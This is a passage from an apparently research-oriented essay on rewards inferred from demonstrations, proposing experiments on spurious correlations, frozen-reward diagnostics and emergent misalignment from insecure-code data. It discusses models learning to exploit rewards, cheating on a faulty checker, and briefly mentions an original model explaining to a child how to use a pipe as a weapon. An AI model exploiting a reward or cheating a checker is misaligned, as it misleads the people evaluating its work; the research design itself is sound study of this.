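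An inferred reward could cause similar harm if a model learned to exploit it in a way it recognised as cheating. Padding an answer to 1,480 tokens might not count as cheating in this sense. Wiliński and colleagues measured the length and quality of the padded answers but didn't test whether the model had become misaligned in other ways.

### What a fair test would need

None of these studies tests whether inferred rewards reduce harmful behaviour under distribution shift. Sun and van der Schaar measure harmlessness, but on new prompts from the same collection as the training prompts. Half of PARED's main test prompts come from a harmlessness dataset, and in one example the original model's response explains to a child how to use a pipe as a weapon, while the SFT and PARED models' responses don't. Those prompts are also of the same kind as the training prompts. The faulty checker in Damani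 and colleagues' experiment is present during training, so the result concerns learning to cheat rather than a later change in conditions. Anthropic's study includes a relevant change, from conversations to agentic tasks, but has no inferred reward.

A fair test would need demonstrations with a known spurious correlate. Suppose an assistant refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones, but in the training data every dangerous request is rude and every harmless one is polite. "Refuse rude requests" then fits the data as well as "refuse dangerous requests". The test would reverse the pattern and count how often the model helps with polite dangerous requests and how often it refuses rude harmless ones. A model already learns a good deal about danger in pretraining, so researchers should vary the strength of the correlation and the length of training.

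A fair comparison between SFT and the inferred reward would use the same starting model and demonstrations for both. Reinforcement learning also gives a model practice, so another version should get the same practice with a reward that doesn't use the demonstrations, as in PARED's "ratings only" runs. If one method picks the best of several answers, the others should get as many attempts. People should judge at least some of the answers, and the researchers should repeat each training run several times.

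Researchers should also freeze the inferred reward and use it to train a new model on the reversed prompts. If the frozen reward scores helping with polite dangerous requests above refusing them, the error is in the reward. If it scores refusing higher but the original policy still helps, the error arose when that policy was trained, and more training on the same reward might fix it.

As a second test, researchers could infer a reward from the 6,000 insecure-code examples that cause emergent misalignment after SFT, train a model on that reward, and ask it the same questions unrelated to coding. A small discriminator that takes only features of the code as input might teach the model only to write insecure code. A large critic like RARO's might use what it learned in pretraining about the kind of person who hides a vulnerability, and reward that character in other tasks too.
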